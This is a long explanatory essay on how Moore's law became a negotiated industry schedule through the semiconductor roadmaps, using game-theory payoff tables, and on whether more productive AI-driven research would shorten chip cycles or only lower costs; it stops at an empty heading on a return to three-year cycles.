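# Moore's law as an industry target, and whether AI would speed it up or make it cheaper

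## What is Moore's law, and what would make it a target?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, usually two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. The law is named after Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject describes it as an observation, not a law of physics, that became a target for Intel and its competitors. In the 1990s chipmakers wrote the doubling into shared roadmaps, which were published tables of what each part of the industry had to be able to do by which year.

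Whether Moore's law is an observation or a target matters for forecasts about AI. If AI makes research more productive, chipmakers could release the next generation of chips sooner, or spend less to release it on the usual schedule. Which they would do depends a good deal on why the doubling was regular.

### From one year to two, and the 18 months in between

Moore's original argument was about cost. A packaged chip costs roughly the same however many components it carries, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. But more complex chips are more likely to be faulty, and past some point the loss from faulty chips outweighs the saving. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number in between. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component.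 He saw the number doubling every year and expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 in 1975.

The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that Moore drew his line through only five points, for the years 1959 to 1964. Sixteen doublings from a single transistor in 1959 give his figure of 65,000. He calculated that 65,000 components would fit on a quarter of a square inch at the dimensions manufacturers already used, so the forecast did not require smaller transistors.

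Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) estimated that complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called cleverness, meaning that engineers had learned to waste less of the chip's surface on isolation and wiring. He saw no reason for the first two trends to change, but he thought cleverness might add only another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

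The origin of the 18-month figure is less clear. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, treats it as folklore, the midpoint between the periods in Moore's two statements. It also fit memory chips (DRAM, the standard working memory of a computer), whose capacity typically quadrupled every three years, or doubled every 18 months. Another account credits David House, an Intel executive, who was talking about chip performance. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, asked about the number and found nobody who could trace it to a source.

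Mollick also measured the rate himself. He plotted 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found a doubling roughly every 26 months. This is slower than the folklore's quadrupling in three years, but he counted transistors per square millimetre, while the folklore counts them per chip, and chips were also growing. Flamm estimates that the area of a memory chip rose about 1.4 times with each generation. Four times as many transistors on 1.4 times the area is a density gain of about 2.9 times in three years, or a doubling in roughly two. For the same product, then, 18 months can be the correct doubling time per chip and two years the correct one per square millimetre.

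### Nodes, cycles and what compounding does to them

Chipmakers increase density in steps called nodes. Each node is one generation of manufacturing technology, with its own equipment for printing patterns on silicon. The cycle is the time from one node to the next. The industry's worldwide planning body, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), defined a node in *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) as a reduction of the critical length on the chip to about 0.7 of its former size.

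The 0.7 comes from geometry. If a transistor takes up a square with sides of length 1, shrinking the sides to 0.7 reduces the area to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so two transistors fit where one did. Two such steps roughly halve the length and quadruple the density. Node names shrink by about the same factor at each step: 250 nanometres, then 180, 130, 90, 65 and 45.

A doubling every *T* years means annual growth of 2^(1/*T*) − 1, and small differences in *T* become large ones over a decade.

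| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth in ten years | Where the interval comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | about 1,000× | Moore in 1965 |
| 18 months | 59% | about 100× | Industry folklore |
| 2 years | 41% | 32× | Moore in 1975 |
| 3 years | 26% | about 10× | One node every three years, from shrinking alone |

After ten years, a two-year cycle therefore yields about three times as many transistors per unit of area as a three-year cycle, and after twenty years, ten times as many. The difference looks modest in terms of line width, which ITRS put as shrinking by 10.9% a year on the three-year cycle and 15.9% on the two-year one.

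Node names have since stopped matching any length on the chip. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* dates the change to the 22- and 28-nanometre generation. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports that imec, a research centre that works with the leading chipmakers, plans a new generation about every three years, with yearly improvements in between. The coming nodes are named A14, A10, A7, A5 and A3. Those numbers still fall by roughly the old factor, but the basic footprint of a logic cell (its height times the spacing of the transistor gates) falls by only about a fifth at most steps, where a true node would halve it. Multiplying out imec's figures gives a density gain of about 3.2 times between today's 2-nanometre class and 2038, compared with 64 times if density doubled every two years. A node's name is therefore not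 a reliable guide to its density. The footprint does understate what a buyer will get, because it leaves out any gains from stacking whole chips in one package.

### Density, cost and speed

People use "Moore's law" for at least three quantities, which have often moved at different rates. An analyst asked Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, whether he meant density, transistors per dollar, performance or just a steady cadence. Gelsinger chose a doubling of transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Pat Gelsinger on 'Super Moore's Law,' Making Multi-Billion Dollar Bets*. Fortune (2024) declared the law strictly speaking invalid because the number of transistors on a chip no longer doubles every two years, but Intel maintains that the pace continues. Intel includes advanced packaging among the means and aims to fit a trillion transistors in one package.

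Cost needs its own sum. Flamm writes it, in effect, as

cost per component = (processing cost per unit of area × area of the chip) ÷ components per chip

Moore's law concerns only the last term. In principle, a chip with four times the components could be much larger, and each component could cost more than before. Flamm calculates how fast costs fall under the historical pattern, in which a new node arrives every three years, processing cost per unit of area stays constant, and each new chip carries four times the components on twice the area. The cost of a component then halves in three years, a fall of 21% a year. If designers also pack components more tightly, so that the area grows only 1.4 times, the cost falls 30% a year, which is about the average annual fall in memory prices between 1974 and 1995. With a new node every two years, the two rates are 29% and 41%.

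The average combines two different rates. Memory prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 40.4% a year from 1975 to 1985 but by 19.9% a year from 1985 to 1994. New generations typically came every three years in both periods. Flamm suspects that prices fell faster in the earlier decade because Japanese manufacturers had made wafer processing cheaper, though he says swings in demand and trade policy may also have played a part. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, so this evidence is limited. It still shows that prices for the product that set the industry's pace could fall at different rates while new generations arrived on roughly the same schedule.

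Computing speed is even less closely tied to Moore's law. Moore noted in 1965 that smaller structures can run faster for the same power per unit of area, and for decades each shrink gave chip designers more speed with little extra effort. This relation, called Dennard scaling, stopped holding in the mid-2000s, but transistor counts kept rising. Speed can also rise without new transistors. Mollick gives the example of Intel's 486 processor, which went from 20 million instructions a second in 1989 to 41 million in 1991 with the same transistor count. A forecast of computing speed can therefore be wrong when a forecast of node dates is right, and vice versa.

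### Three readings of a regular curve

One possible explanation for the regular doubling is that the technology set the rate. Smaller transistors were cheaper and, for a long time, faster, so every shrink paid for itself, and engineers learned to print finer lines and avoid defects at a rate that nobody chose. The slowdown of the 1970s fits this explanation rather well. Moore lengthened his doubling interval because one source of improvement was running out. He had expected a new type of memory chip to extend it for a few more years, but background radiation caused errors in those chips. According to Mollick, the doubling then slowed almost at once, despite having been annual for ten years.

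Moore told Mollick that he did not think anybody planned a business around the 1975 forecast. Companies later did, which supports a second reading of the law as a self-fulfilling expectation. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015) quotes Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who named the law, calling it "a tangible belief in the future". Flamm applies the second reading to the years up to the end of the 1980s. He argues that companies kept to the timetable probably because each believed that its competitors would, even where a different schedule might have earned all of them more. He sees no technical or physical reason why the law had to hold.

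On the third reading, Moore's law is a schedule that firms negotiate. Flamm dates this to the 1990s, when American chipmakers and their suppliers began to agree in detail on what had to be ready and when. He describes the later international version as a truce among fierce competitors. The 2001 ITRS is less definite, calling itself both the result of worldwide consensus building and a prediction of the main trends. Two years later, the ITRS reported that companies often treated its figures as targets to reach ahead of schedule, so the agreement was a loose one.

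These readings can all be partly true, and Flamm in effect assigns the second and third to successive periods. But they imply different outcomes when research becomes easier. In an invented example, a firm spends $2 billion on research over two years to develop a node, and a new tool doubles each researcher's output.

If technical limits set the pace of Moore's law, the firm keeps its researchers busy and finishes the node early. If research were the only bottleneck, the node would take one year instead of two, and transistor counts would grow about 1,000-fold per decade instead of 32-fold. Factories and test wafers also take time, so the actual gain would be smaller.

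If the rate is a shared expectation, finishing early may be worth little, because equipment suppliers will not be ready and customers have planned for the usual date. The firm does better to take two years and spend $1 billion. But if enough firms come to believe that their rivals will use the tool to move faster, the expectation can shift all at once, and every firm has to hurry. On this reading, the date stays the same for a while and may then suddenly move earlier.

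If the schedule is negotiated, the date holds until the negotiators next meet. They could then choose to shorten the cycle, leave it unchanged and keep the savings, or lengthen it. Flamm warned that "what the roadmap gives, the roadmap can also take away."

On any of the three readings, the work may also be getting harder. If the next node needs twice as much research as the last one, a tool that doubles research output leaves both the date and the budget unchanged. An observer would see no effect, even though without the tool the node would have come late or cost twice as much to develop.

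The Moore's law curve plots transistors against time and leaves out what firms spent to stay on it. Its steady trend could come from a technology that improves at its own rate, or from firms that spent whatever it took to meet a schedule. In the first case, more productive research should make transistor counts rise faster. In the second, it might only lower research spending, which someone extrapolating the curve would not see. Predicting the effect therefore depends on which of these explains why the semiconductor industry kept to its two- or three-year pace.

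## How did the semiconductor roadmaps turn a doubling rate into a schedule?

Moore published his forecast in 1965, but American chipmakers didn't start writing shared technology plans until 1987. By then people in the industry trusted the doubling enough that a committee could assume the rate and work out what it required.

### From one company's forecast to an industry's belief

Moore's forecast was partly a company plan from the start. The last point on his 1965 graph was a chip that Fairchild was still developing. Lécuyer (2020) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore designed the law as a tool and used it, first at Fairchild and then at Intel, to drive work on new processes and products, sell chips and outcompete other semiconductor firms.

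Lécuyer's account is hard to reconcile with Moore's remark to Mollick that nobody planned a business around the 1975 forecast. But Moore was recalling a single talk from thirty years earlier, while Lécuyer drew on Moore's papers and interviews with people who had worked at Intel. Both accounts can be right if Intel's use of the law grew after 1975.

Mollick traces the wider belief in Moore's law to two articles that Robert Noyce, Moore's partner in founding Intel, published in 1977 in *Science* and *Scientific American*. Noyce reused Moore's 1975 graph with a different caption. Moore had plotted only complex circuits and left a gap between 1965 and 1968 because no product of those years came close to what factories could make. Noyce's caption mentioned only circuit complexity, so readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth. Many other writers copied the graph. Mollick concedes that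 his evidence for the articles' influence is circumstantial. Still, by 1996 Schaller's *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* was calling the law the benchmark of progress in semiconductors.

Around 1980, companies also began to lose market share when they fell behind the doubling rate. Between 1976 and 1979, the Japanese government put about $250 million into joint research by five electronics companies, covering 40% of the cost. Most American manufacturers were late with the 64-kilobit memory chip because they were trying out methods they would need for the next generation. The Japanese companies upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they held three-quarters of the world market for memory chips. Mollick argues that in earlier generations, the American delays would have postponed the chip for everyone.

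Intel could set a pace for its own engineers but not for the outside suppliers of its materials and manufacturing equipment, and a new node requires all of these at the same time. If the light-sensitive coating is two years late, the new printing machine stands idle. Lécuyer says this dependence is why Moore and his closest associates promoted the law so heavily throughout the industry and later established the roadmaps. Suppliers also had a reason to want a common date, since only one customer would pay for a machine that fit only that customer's timetable.

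Lécuyer adds that the roadmaps made Intel more competitive and helped it dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. The common schedule was never neutral, because Moore was chairman of Intel's board when he led the committee behind the first industry-wide roadmap.

### A faster plan that the industry did not adopt

American chipmakers lost their lead to Japan in the mid-1980s and responded with joint research. In 1987 they founded SEMATECH, a consortium half funded by the US government. Spencer and Seidel, who both worked for the consortium, recount in *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004) that about 20 planners from the future member companies held workshops between June 1987 and March 1988. The planners listed some 30 topics, including lithography (printing the pattern of a circuit onto silicon), etching, cleaning and robotics. The results became SEMATECH's first five-year plan, which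 matched staff and budget to a sequence of chip generations.

The next plan was to go faster than the historical rate. In April 1991 a presidential advisory committee and the White House science office brought nearly 100 people from companies, universities and government to a workshop called Micro Tech 2000. They had to judge whether the United States could have a competitive 0.12-micrometre (120-nanometre) process by 2000, ahead of existing forecasts, and what it would take. Their roadmap would bring the technology forward by roughly one generation and allow early production of a one-gigabit static memory chip, a fast type of memory, by 2000.

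The advisory committee was about to disband and asked the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chipmakers' trade body, to continue its work. The SIA put Moore in charge of a technology committee, which held its own workshop in November 1992. The two exercises produced considerably different dates.

| Smallest line width | Micro Tech 2000 (1991) | SIA roadmap (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 µm | 1993 | 1995 |
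| 0.25 µm | 1996 | 1998 |
| 0.18 µm | 1998 | 2001 |
| 0.12 µm | 2000 | 2004 |

The first column gives the year in which a static memory chip would need the process, and the second gives the start of production in general, so they do not measure quite the same thing. But the date for the one-gigabit static memory chip itself also moved from 2000 to 2004. According to Spencer and Seidel, people in the industry generally felt that they could accelerate the technology but doubted whether it would pay. The 1992 workshop then went back to the historical trend.

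This suggests that the industry chose its dates partly on economic grounds, rather than just going as fast as it could. A general feeling among engineers is weak evidence that the faster plan would have worked, but later events make it more plausible. Irei's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* dates the 0.13-micrometre generation of processors to July 2001. That is only about a year after the Micro Tech date for a slightly finer process, and three years before the SIA's.

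Participants recalled different reasons for the 1992 roadmap. George Scalise of the SIA said that SEMATECH needed guidance but had no roadmap, even though the consortium had grown out of roadmap workshops. Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, later a US delegate to the international roadmap committee, said that the government had asked which research was most urgent. He also called the first edition a "pretty rushed job", according to the National Research Council's symposium record, *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (2004).

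The second edition, in 1994, was called the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS). Its foreword warned of a significant danger that the US industry would fall behind its historical rate without a common vision and more cooperation. A third edition followed in 1997. In April 1998 the SIA invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to take part, and the roadmap became the ITRS. The 2015 edition was the last. Its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), began with a revised agenda and produced its first report in 2017.

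### How the committees made an edition

For the 1994 edition, a coordinating group began by assuming that the number of bits on a memory chip would keep quadrupling every three years until 2010. That meant doubling every 18 months, a rate from industry folklore that now had official standing. Many experts objected that the industry could hardly keep up this pace. Spencer and Seidel report that the group kept the old rate because it could not agree on when or by how much progress would slow. This left the burden of proof on those who expected the doubling to stop.

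The group applied the fourfold rule to memory and set slower targets for other products. In the same 1994 table, transistor density on processors rises from 4 million to 90 million per square centimetre in 15 years, doubling about every 3.3 years. Irei suggests that memory set the pace because its design changed little between generations, which made the generations easy to compare, and because the planners expected memory to need smaller features first.

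From the rate, the group derived a table of overall characteristics, with one column for each generation. The 1992 version shows how a single density goal divides into separate jobs. Between 1992 and 1995, memory chips were to go from 16 to 64 megabits while their area grew from 132 to 200 square millimetres and the line width shrank from 0.5 to 0.35 micrometres. The required factor of four then breaks down as

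4 ≈ 1.5 (larger chip) × 2.0 (finer lines) × 1.3 (tighter layout)

The people who kept wafers clean were responsible for the first factor, since a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Lithography engineers were responsible for the second, and memory cell designers for the third. If one group fell short, another had to make up the difference or the chip would miss its target.

The planners divided costs in the same way. The 1992 table allowed $4.00 of processing per square centimetre of wafer in 1992 and $3.50 in 2007. Of this, 35% was for lithography, 25% for metal layers and etching, 20% for cleaning, 15% for furnaces and implanting, and 5% for measurement. Lithography therefore had $1.40 per square centimetre for lines of 0.5 micrometres in 1992, and would have about $1.23 for lines of 0.10 micrometres in 2007. The roadmap was thus a schedule for costs as well as dimensions, so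 a machine that could print the lines on time but at twice the cost would not have met it.

Technology working groups then turned the general table into requirements for their own fields. There were 11 groups in 1992 and eight in 1994, when the organisers merged several. The coordinating group also published targets for defects, the number of masks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern), supply voltage, layers of wiring and external connections per chip. Each target affected several groups. More connections, for example, meant new work for the engineers who designed packages and those who built test equipment.

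About 200 people attended the workshop in 1992 and almost 300 in 1994. Doering told the National Research Council symposium that by the time of the ITRS there were about 200 American participants, almost half from chipmakers and about 30% from their suppliers. The rest came from consortia, universities, government and other institutions. The chipmakers that would have to buy the new machines were therefore in the same groups as the suppliers that would have to build them.

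After setting a requirement, a group coloured its cell in the ITRS tables to show whether anybody could meet it. White meant that manufacturers had a solution, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew of one fit for manufacturing. Red cells were mostly in the later years, and Irei suspects that the planners chose a 15-year horizon because it was long enough to include them. Flamm told the symposium that participants called the worst gaps "showstoppers" and tried to mobilise people to work on them. Red cells thus showed what research was needed and by when.

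The groups worked through disagreements in several rounds. In 1992 each group circulated a draft among its members, revised it and brought the open issues to a three-day workshop. There the groups met separately and then together, because a decision about lithography could upset the plans for wiring or materials. They repeated this until they agreed or reached the final session, where everybody could join the debate. In 1994 the groups settled most questions before the workshop, which took only one day.

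The committees could agree on a date by which the industry needed finer lines without agreeing on how to print them. Doering recalled that lithography was contentious in 1992, with rival candidates to replace the existing technology. Two years later the lithography group forecast that optical printing would last longer and that something else would eventually replace it, but it named no favourite.

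The international edition led to a dispute about who would be in charge. Scalise recalled a proposal to model its governance on the United Nations, with new leaders every year. He and others thought this would be inefficient, and they prevailed against some resistance, so the SIA, the American trade association, continued to coordinate the roadmap even though five regions sponsored it.

The ITRS committees rewrote the whole roadmap in odd-numbered years and updated its tables in even-numbered ones. Spencer and Seidel put the cost of the American process at about $1 million a year, and they admit that a roadmap is out of date as soon as it is written. Some changes were small, such as the 1994 edition's move of the 2004 line width from 0.12 to 0.13 micrometres. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005) made a larger one. It stopped using a single node to set the pace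 for all chips, because processors and flash memory had begun to match or overtake the working memory that had defined it, and tracked the three products separately.

### One row, followed back to the toolmaker

The row for the smallest line width in the 1994 NTRS shows how far ahead the schedule reached. Irei describes the kind of work the planners expected at each number of years ahead, and who would pay for it. The table below shows his stages alongside that row.

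| Line width | First memory chips due | Bits per chip | Work expected in 1994 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 µm | 1995 | 64 million | Qualifying machines and processes for mass production | Each company for itself |
| 0.25 µm | 1998 | 256 million | As above | Each company for itself |
| 0.18 µm | 2001 | 1 billion | Directed research on known alternatives | Companies, universities and government |
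| 0.13 µm | 2004 | 4 billion | Conceptual research | Companies, universities and government |
| 0.10 µm | 2007 | 16 billion | Search for new ideas | Universities, government laboratories and consortia |
| 0.07 µm | 2010 | 64 billion | As above | Universities, government laboratories and consortia |

The history of the first cell, 0.35 micrometres in 1995, goes back to SEMATECH's founding. For memory chips to ship in 1995, chipmakers needed a working process some time before that, and SEMATECH aimed to have one in 1993. The lithography workshop of 1987–88 started from that goal. Its members knew that a new kind of exposure tool, the machine that prints the pattern, takes many years to develop, so they concluded that they had to make planning decisions quickly. Toolmakers therefore had to start work around 1988 for chips that would ship in 1995.

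If the same lead time applied to the other cells, a new kind of machine for the 0.18-micrometre chips of 2001 had to be in development by 1994, the year the table came out. The corresponding dates were 1997 for 0.13 micrometres and 2003 for 0.07 micrometres. Suppliers would have had two or three generations in development at any one time.

A forecast about AI therefore has to distinguish lead time from cycle. If better research tools cut the lead time from seven years to four, nodes could still arrive every three years. Toolmakers could start later and choose between candidates when they knew more about them. The cycle would shorten only if the companies also scheduled the nodes closer together.

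The 0.35-micrometre node was less orderly, because the planners came close on the date but did not foresee the printing method the industry would use. The workshop's list of candidates included X-rays, but nobody there planned to extend the existing method, I-line, which used a particular line in the ultraviolet light of a mercury lamp. SEMATECH demonstrated its 0.35-micrometre technology by the end of 1993, as planned. But the industry did not decide to use I-line for this node until 1994, according to Spencer and Seidel, and Irei dates the first 0.35-micrometre processors to March 1995.

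Doering had seen the same kind of mistake before. When he joined Texas Instruments, engineers expected optical printing to fail at about 1 micrometre, but the industry was still using it at about 0.1 micrometres. The industry can still meet a target date despite such errors if a company finds a cheaper way to do it. The seven-year lead was an upper estimate in this case, because extending a known technology took less time than building a new one.

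### How the dates entered budgets

The roadmaps affected spending most clearly at SEMATECH. The 1992 roadmap concluded that the industry was investing too much in fabrication compared with design, testing and packaging, and in 1993 SEMATECH's board ordered new programmes in the neglected fields. The roadmap became the consortium's strategic plan, and its managers organised their work under the same technical headings. The US government used the roadmap to help choose which semiconductor research to fund.

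A chipmaker could use the table to make a first estimate of what a new factory would have to achieve. In the 1992 figures, a 64-megabit memory chip in 1995 takes up 2 square centimetres of wafer at $3.90 per square centimetre, so processing costs $7.80. A 256-megabit chip in 1998 takes up 3.2 square centimetres at $3.80, or about $12.16. Processing cost per megabit falls from about 12 cents to just under 5 cents in three years. These sums leave out faulty chips, packaging, testing and design, but a chipmaker could still compare them with its own price forecast to see what would happen if it kept the old factory for another cycle while its competitors moved on. Spencer and Seidel report that many organisations used the roadmap to set development plans and rank their investments.

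Suppliers took a greater risk, because they had to spend first. In the 1990s the industry planned to move from 200-millimetre wafers to larger ones. The 1992 table left the new size open, up to 400 millimetres. The 1994 edition specified 300 millimetres for the 0.18- and 0.13-micrometre generations, 2.25 times the area of the old wafer. Scalise said the change was far too costly for any one company, so companies had to make it together.

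Toolmakers prepared for the date in the roadmap, but the chipmakers moved after that date. Taking part in the roadmap had not committed them to buying anything. The economist David Mowery told the National Research Council symposium that the toolmakers had taken on the cost of a new generation of equipment at the wrong time. In a hypothetical case, a toolmaker that has spent $300 million and pays 10% interest loses another $63 million if its customers arrive two years late. Mowery thought that firms paid more when they took the roadmap's timeline literally, but he did not blame the roadmap itself, which cannot remove uncertainty. Scalise blamed the economy and the industry's cycle of booms and slumps.

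### Why competitors could plan together

Competitors who meet to discuss the timing of new technology risk breaking antitrust law. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced this risk for joint research, though it did not create a full exemption, as people often assume. Courts must judge joint research by the rule of reason, which means they weigh its benefits against any harm to competition before condemning it. If a consortium registers with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual damage, instead of the three times that amount usual in antitrust cases.

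Flamm said at the symposium that this law made the roadmap collaboration explicitly legal. He knew of no earlier case of a competitive industry cooperating only on technology investment, without forming a cartel or monopoly. W. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who moderated the discussion, agreed that the collaboration would be judged under the rule of reason and would not be subject to triple damages.

Another participant asked why the same companies had coordinated their research so well but had not coordinated their investment in factories at all. Scalise answered that joint work was meant to give companies the technical means to compete, and that manufacturing was one of the ways they competed. The two also differ legally, because companies that jointly decide how much capacity to build are close to jointly deciding how much to sell. So the roadmap gave a date for a technology to be ready, but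 each company decided how many chips to make with it and what to charge.

### Assessment of needs or plan?

The people who ran the roadmaps tended to play down their authority. Scalise said a "roadmap is just a roadmap", as opposed to an architect's blueprint. McFadden described it as a way to communicate options and gaps, with the work left to competing companies. The 2005 ITRS describes its purpose as a reference for requirements, possible solutions and their timing. Irei largely agrees, comparing the roadmaps to advice from expert consultants because they ignored how markets behave and did not assign research tasks. But he also calls them master plans that coordinated research in the critical fields.

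Both descriptions fit, depending on who was using the tables. SEMATECH ran its programmes by them, so for the consortium they were a plan. A toolmaker could ignore them, but it would then have to guess when its customers and the makers of complementary equipment would be ready. Chipmakers had the most freedom. No organisation could punish them for buying late, as they did with the larger wafers, or for trying to beat the published date, as several did when the cycle shortened in the late 1990s.

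The roadmap's claim to be only an assessment is weakest about the rate. Engineers could assess what a 0.13-micrometre chip would need, but its date, 2004, came from assuming that the historical rate would continue. In 1994 the coordinating group kept that assumption because its members could not agree on another. Once the table was published, companies had a reason to plan for that date because others were preparing for it. Mowery saw a risk that such a consensus could crowd out less orthodox technologies.

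If AI had made research much easier in 1994, the working groups would have noticed it first in the table cells that had no known solutions. More of those cells would have had a solution, or a cheaper one. The coordinating group could still have kept the dates at the top of the table. The industry had set a precedent only two years earlier by rejecting the faster Micro Tech schedule.

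## Why did rival firms keep to one pace?

The companies that wrote the roadmap were competitors, and nobody could punish a chipmaker for ignoring it, yet they released new nodes at nearly the same times. The usual explanation is "coordination", a word that covers two different relationships. A chipmaker and a toolmaker need each other's product at the same time, so a published date can settle the timing between them. It has much less influence on rival chipmakers, because they are in a race and each would be glad if the other were late.

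### Chipmakers and toolmakers

Suppose a chipmaker and a toolmaker must each plan for a two-year or three-year cycle before knowing what the other will do. The profits below are made up for illustration. The chipmaker's profit comes first in each cell.

| | Toolmaker plans for two years | Toolmaker plans for three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker plans for two years | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Chipmaker plans for three years | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

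If both firms plan for two years, a firm that switches alone cuts its profit from 4 to 1, and if both plan for three years, from 3 to 1. Both matched outcomes are therefore stable, even though both firms would earn more on the two-year cycle. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The firms settle on a cycle based on what each expects the other to do.

How sure does the chipmaker have to be? If it thinks the toolmaker will plan for two years with probability *p*, its average profits are

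two-year plan: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

three-year plan: 1*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*

The two-year plan is better when *p* is above 40%. A published date is a coordination target because it can work without enforcement, just by raising expectations above that point.

In practice, a mismatch doesn't hurt both sides equally. When chipmakers put off the move to 300-millimetre wafers, the toolmakers had already paid for the new machines. If a toolmaker that is ready too early loses 1 instead of earning 1, it needs to be about 57% sure that its customers will move to the faster cycle before it plans for that cycle itself. A believable date was therefore more useful to toolmakers than to chipmakers.

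The problem grew as the industry split into separate businesses. Flamm (2004) describes this history in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Leading Edge Semiconductors*. Assembly and testing became a separate business in the 1960s, and materials and equipment followed in the 1970s. Companies that only design chips appeared in the 1980s, and companies that only manufacture them in the 1990s. Each split meant firms had to guess a date that one management could previously have set.

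### Chipmakers and their rivals

Now take two chipmakers that sell similar products. These profits are again an illustration.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker goes slowly | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Chipmaker goes fast | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the rival goes slowly, the chipmaker earns 5 by going fast and 4 by going slowly. If the rival goes fast, the chipmaker earns 3 by going fast and 1 by going slowly. Going fast earns more either way, and the rival faces the same payoffs. Both therefore go fast and earn 3, although each would earn 4 if both went slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and publishing a slower date doesn't solve it, because each firm would profit from beating that date.

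Flamm (2009) describes something close to this in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*. He had already argued that firms kept to the Moore's law timetable because they expected their rivals to, whether or not it maximised profit. He thinks the faster cycle of the late 1990s was hard to leave for a similar reason. A company gains no advantage by slowing down if its rivals slow down too, and it may lose a great deal if they don't.

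Flamm says that a firm can hardly slow down as long as there is "a decent probability" that its rivals will keep up the pace. In the table that probability is irrelevant, because going fast is always better. To get Flamm's version, the reward for going fast alone has to be smaller, say 3.5 instead of 5. Both firms going slowly is then stable too, since neither would give up 4 for 3.5. But if *q* is the probability that the rival goes fast, going slowly brings 4 − 3*q* on average and going fast brings 3.5 − 0.5*q*, so either firm will start the race if it thinks *q* is above 20%.

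If that reward is 3.5, a believable joint announcement could slow the industry down, but if it is 5, it could not. Some testimony supports the higher figure. At the 2001 meeting that the National Research Council recorded, the economist Dale Jorgenson asked why new generations were arriving every two years when the roadmap had projected three. Robert Doering of Texas Instruments answered that adopting the two-year cycle had been "purely competitive". He was well placed to know, but this is one engineer's judgement.

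Chipmakers also might not have earned more on a slower cycle. Flamm's 2004 figures show that the variable profit margin of American chip manufacturing rose from 40% in the late 1980s to 65% in the late 1990s, as the pace picked up. He suggests that a shift towards microprocessors and the outsourcing of manufacturing may explain the rise. Variable margins also exclude fixed costs such as research, which were the costs people complained about.

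Some people in the industry thought a slower cycle would leave everyone worse off. In *The R&D Crisis*, Hutcheson (2005) argued that chip and electronics markets would then grow much more slowly, forcing companies to limit growth in their research spending, which would lengthen the cycle further. He called this "a downward spiral that no one would want to initiate". The 2001 edition of the ITRS rested on the related premise that a fall of about 25% a year in the cost per function would help the market grow by about 17% a year. If that is right, two slow chipmakers might earn 2 each instead of 4. They would still race, but slowing down together would not have made them better off.

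### Who asked for a slower cycle

Flamm reports repeated calls to improve profits by slowing down, because research and new manufacturing technology had high fixed costs. He doesn't say who made these calls, but a few are on record.

*Get ready for slowdown in device shrinks* (Lineback, 2003) reports a speech that Karen Brown, deputy director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, gave that February to about two hundred lithography experts in California. Brown said that optical printing tools and masks could not keep up with the roadmap's accelerated targets. She also thought that the industry had concentrated on feature size since the mid-1990s and lost sight of cost. She proposed a break from shrinking features every two years, a "lithographer's vacation", so that the specialists could work on making production cheaper. The audience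 laughed nervously.

Suppliers had more direct reasons to complain. The *Review of the 2001 ITRS update* called the acceleration "very troublesome" for mask makers, who had less time to develop each generation and were falling behind what chipmakers required. SEMI, the trade body for equipment and materials makers, commissioned a white paper, which Silicon Semiconductor's *Warning as R&D GAP Grows* summarises. The white paper forecast that by 2010 these companies could afford $10.4 billion of research a year but would need to spend $16.2 billion to stay on Moore's law. It proposed five remedies, including lower research costs, partnerships and government money. Ron Leckie, whose firm wrote the paper, added a sixth, which was to let progress slow to a pace the industry could afford.

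That pace would have been roughly one node every 3.1 years, close to the old three-year cycle. If $16.2 billion a year pays for a node every two years, each node costs $32.4 billion, which would take about 3.1 years to fund at $10.4 billion a year. This assumes that a node's total cost is the same however long it takes to develop. If slower development is cheaper, the cycle would be somewhat shorter.

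Hutcheson saw the same problem. He projected that research spending would grow by 12.2% a year and chip sales by 6.5%, and concluded that either Moore's law had to slow or research had to become more efficient. He wanted more efficient research, and by his argument the industry would need better research methods just to keep its existing dates.

The named critics were mostly people who would not have had to slow down themselves: a government official, a consultant and the journalist Tom Foremski. In *Give Moore's Law a rest* (December 2004), Foremski wanted software engineers to supply the performance gains for a while. Suppliers suffered from the pace, but they were also competing with each other, and a toolmaker that skipped a generation risked losing its customers to one that didn't.

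Chipmakers could not easily have agreed to a slower cycle either. The 1984 research act reduced the legal risk of joint research, but probably not the risk of a contract to hold back new products. Without a contract, each company would have had to trust the others, and proposals to slow AI development face the same problem. Semiconductor Digest reports that three of the largest chipmakers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, later invested over $1 billion in a supplier instead, the lithography machine maker ASML.

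### Forecasts of a return to three years

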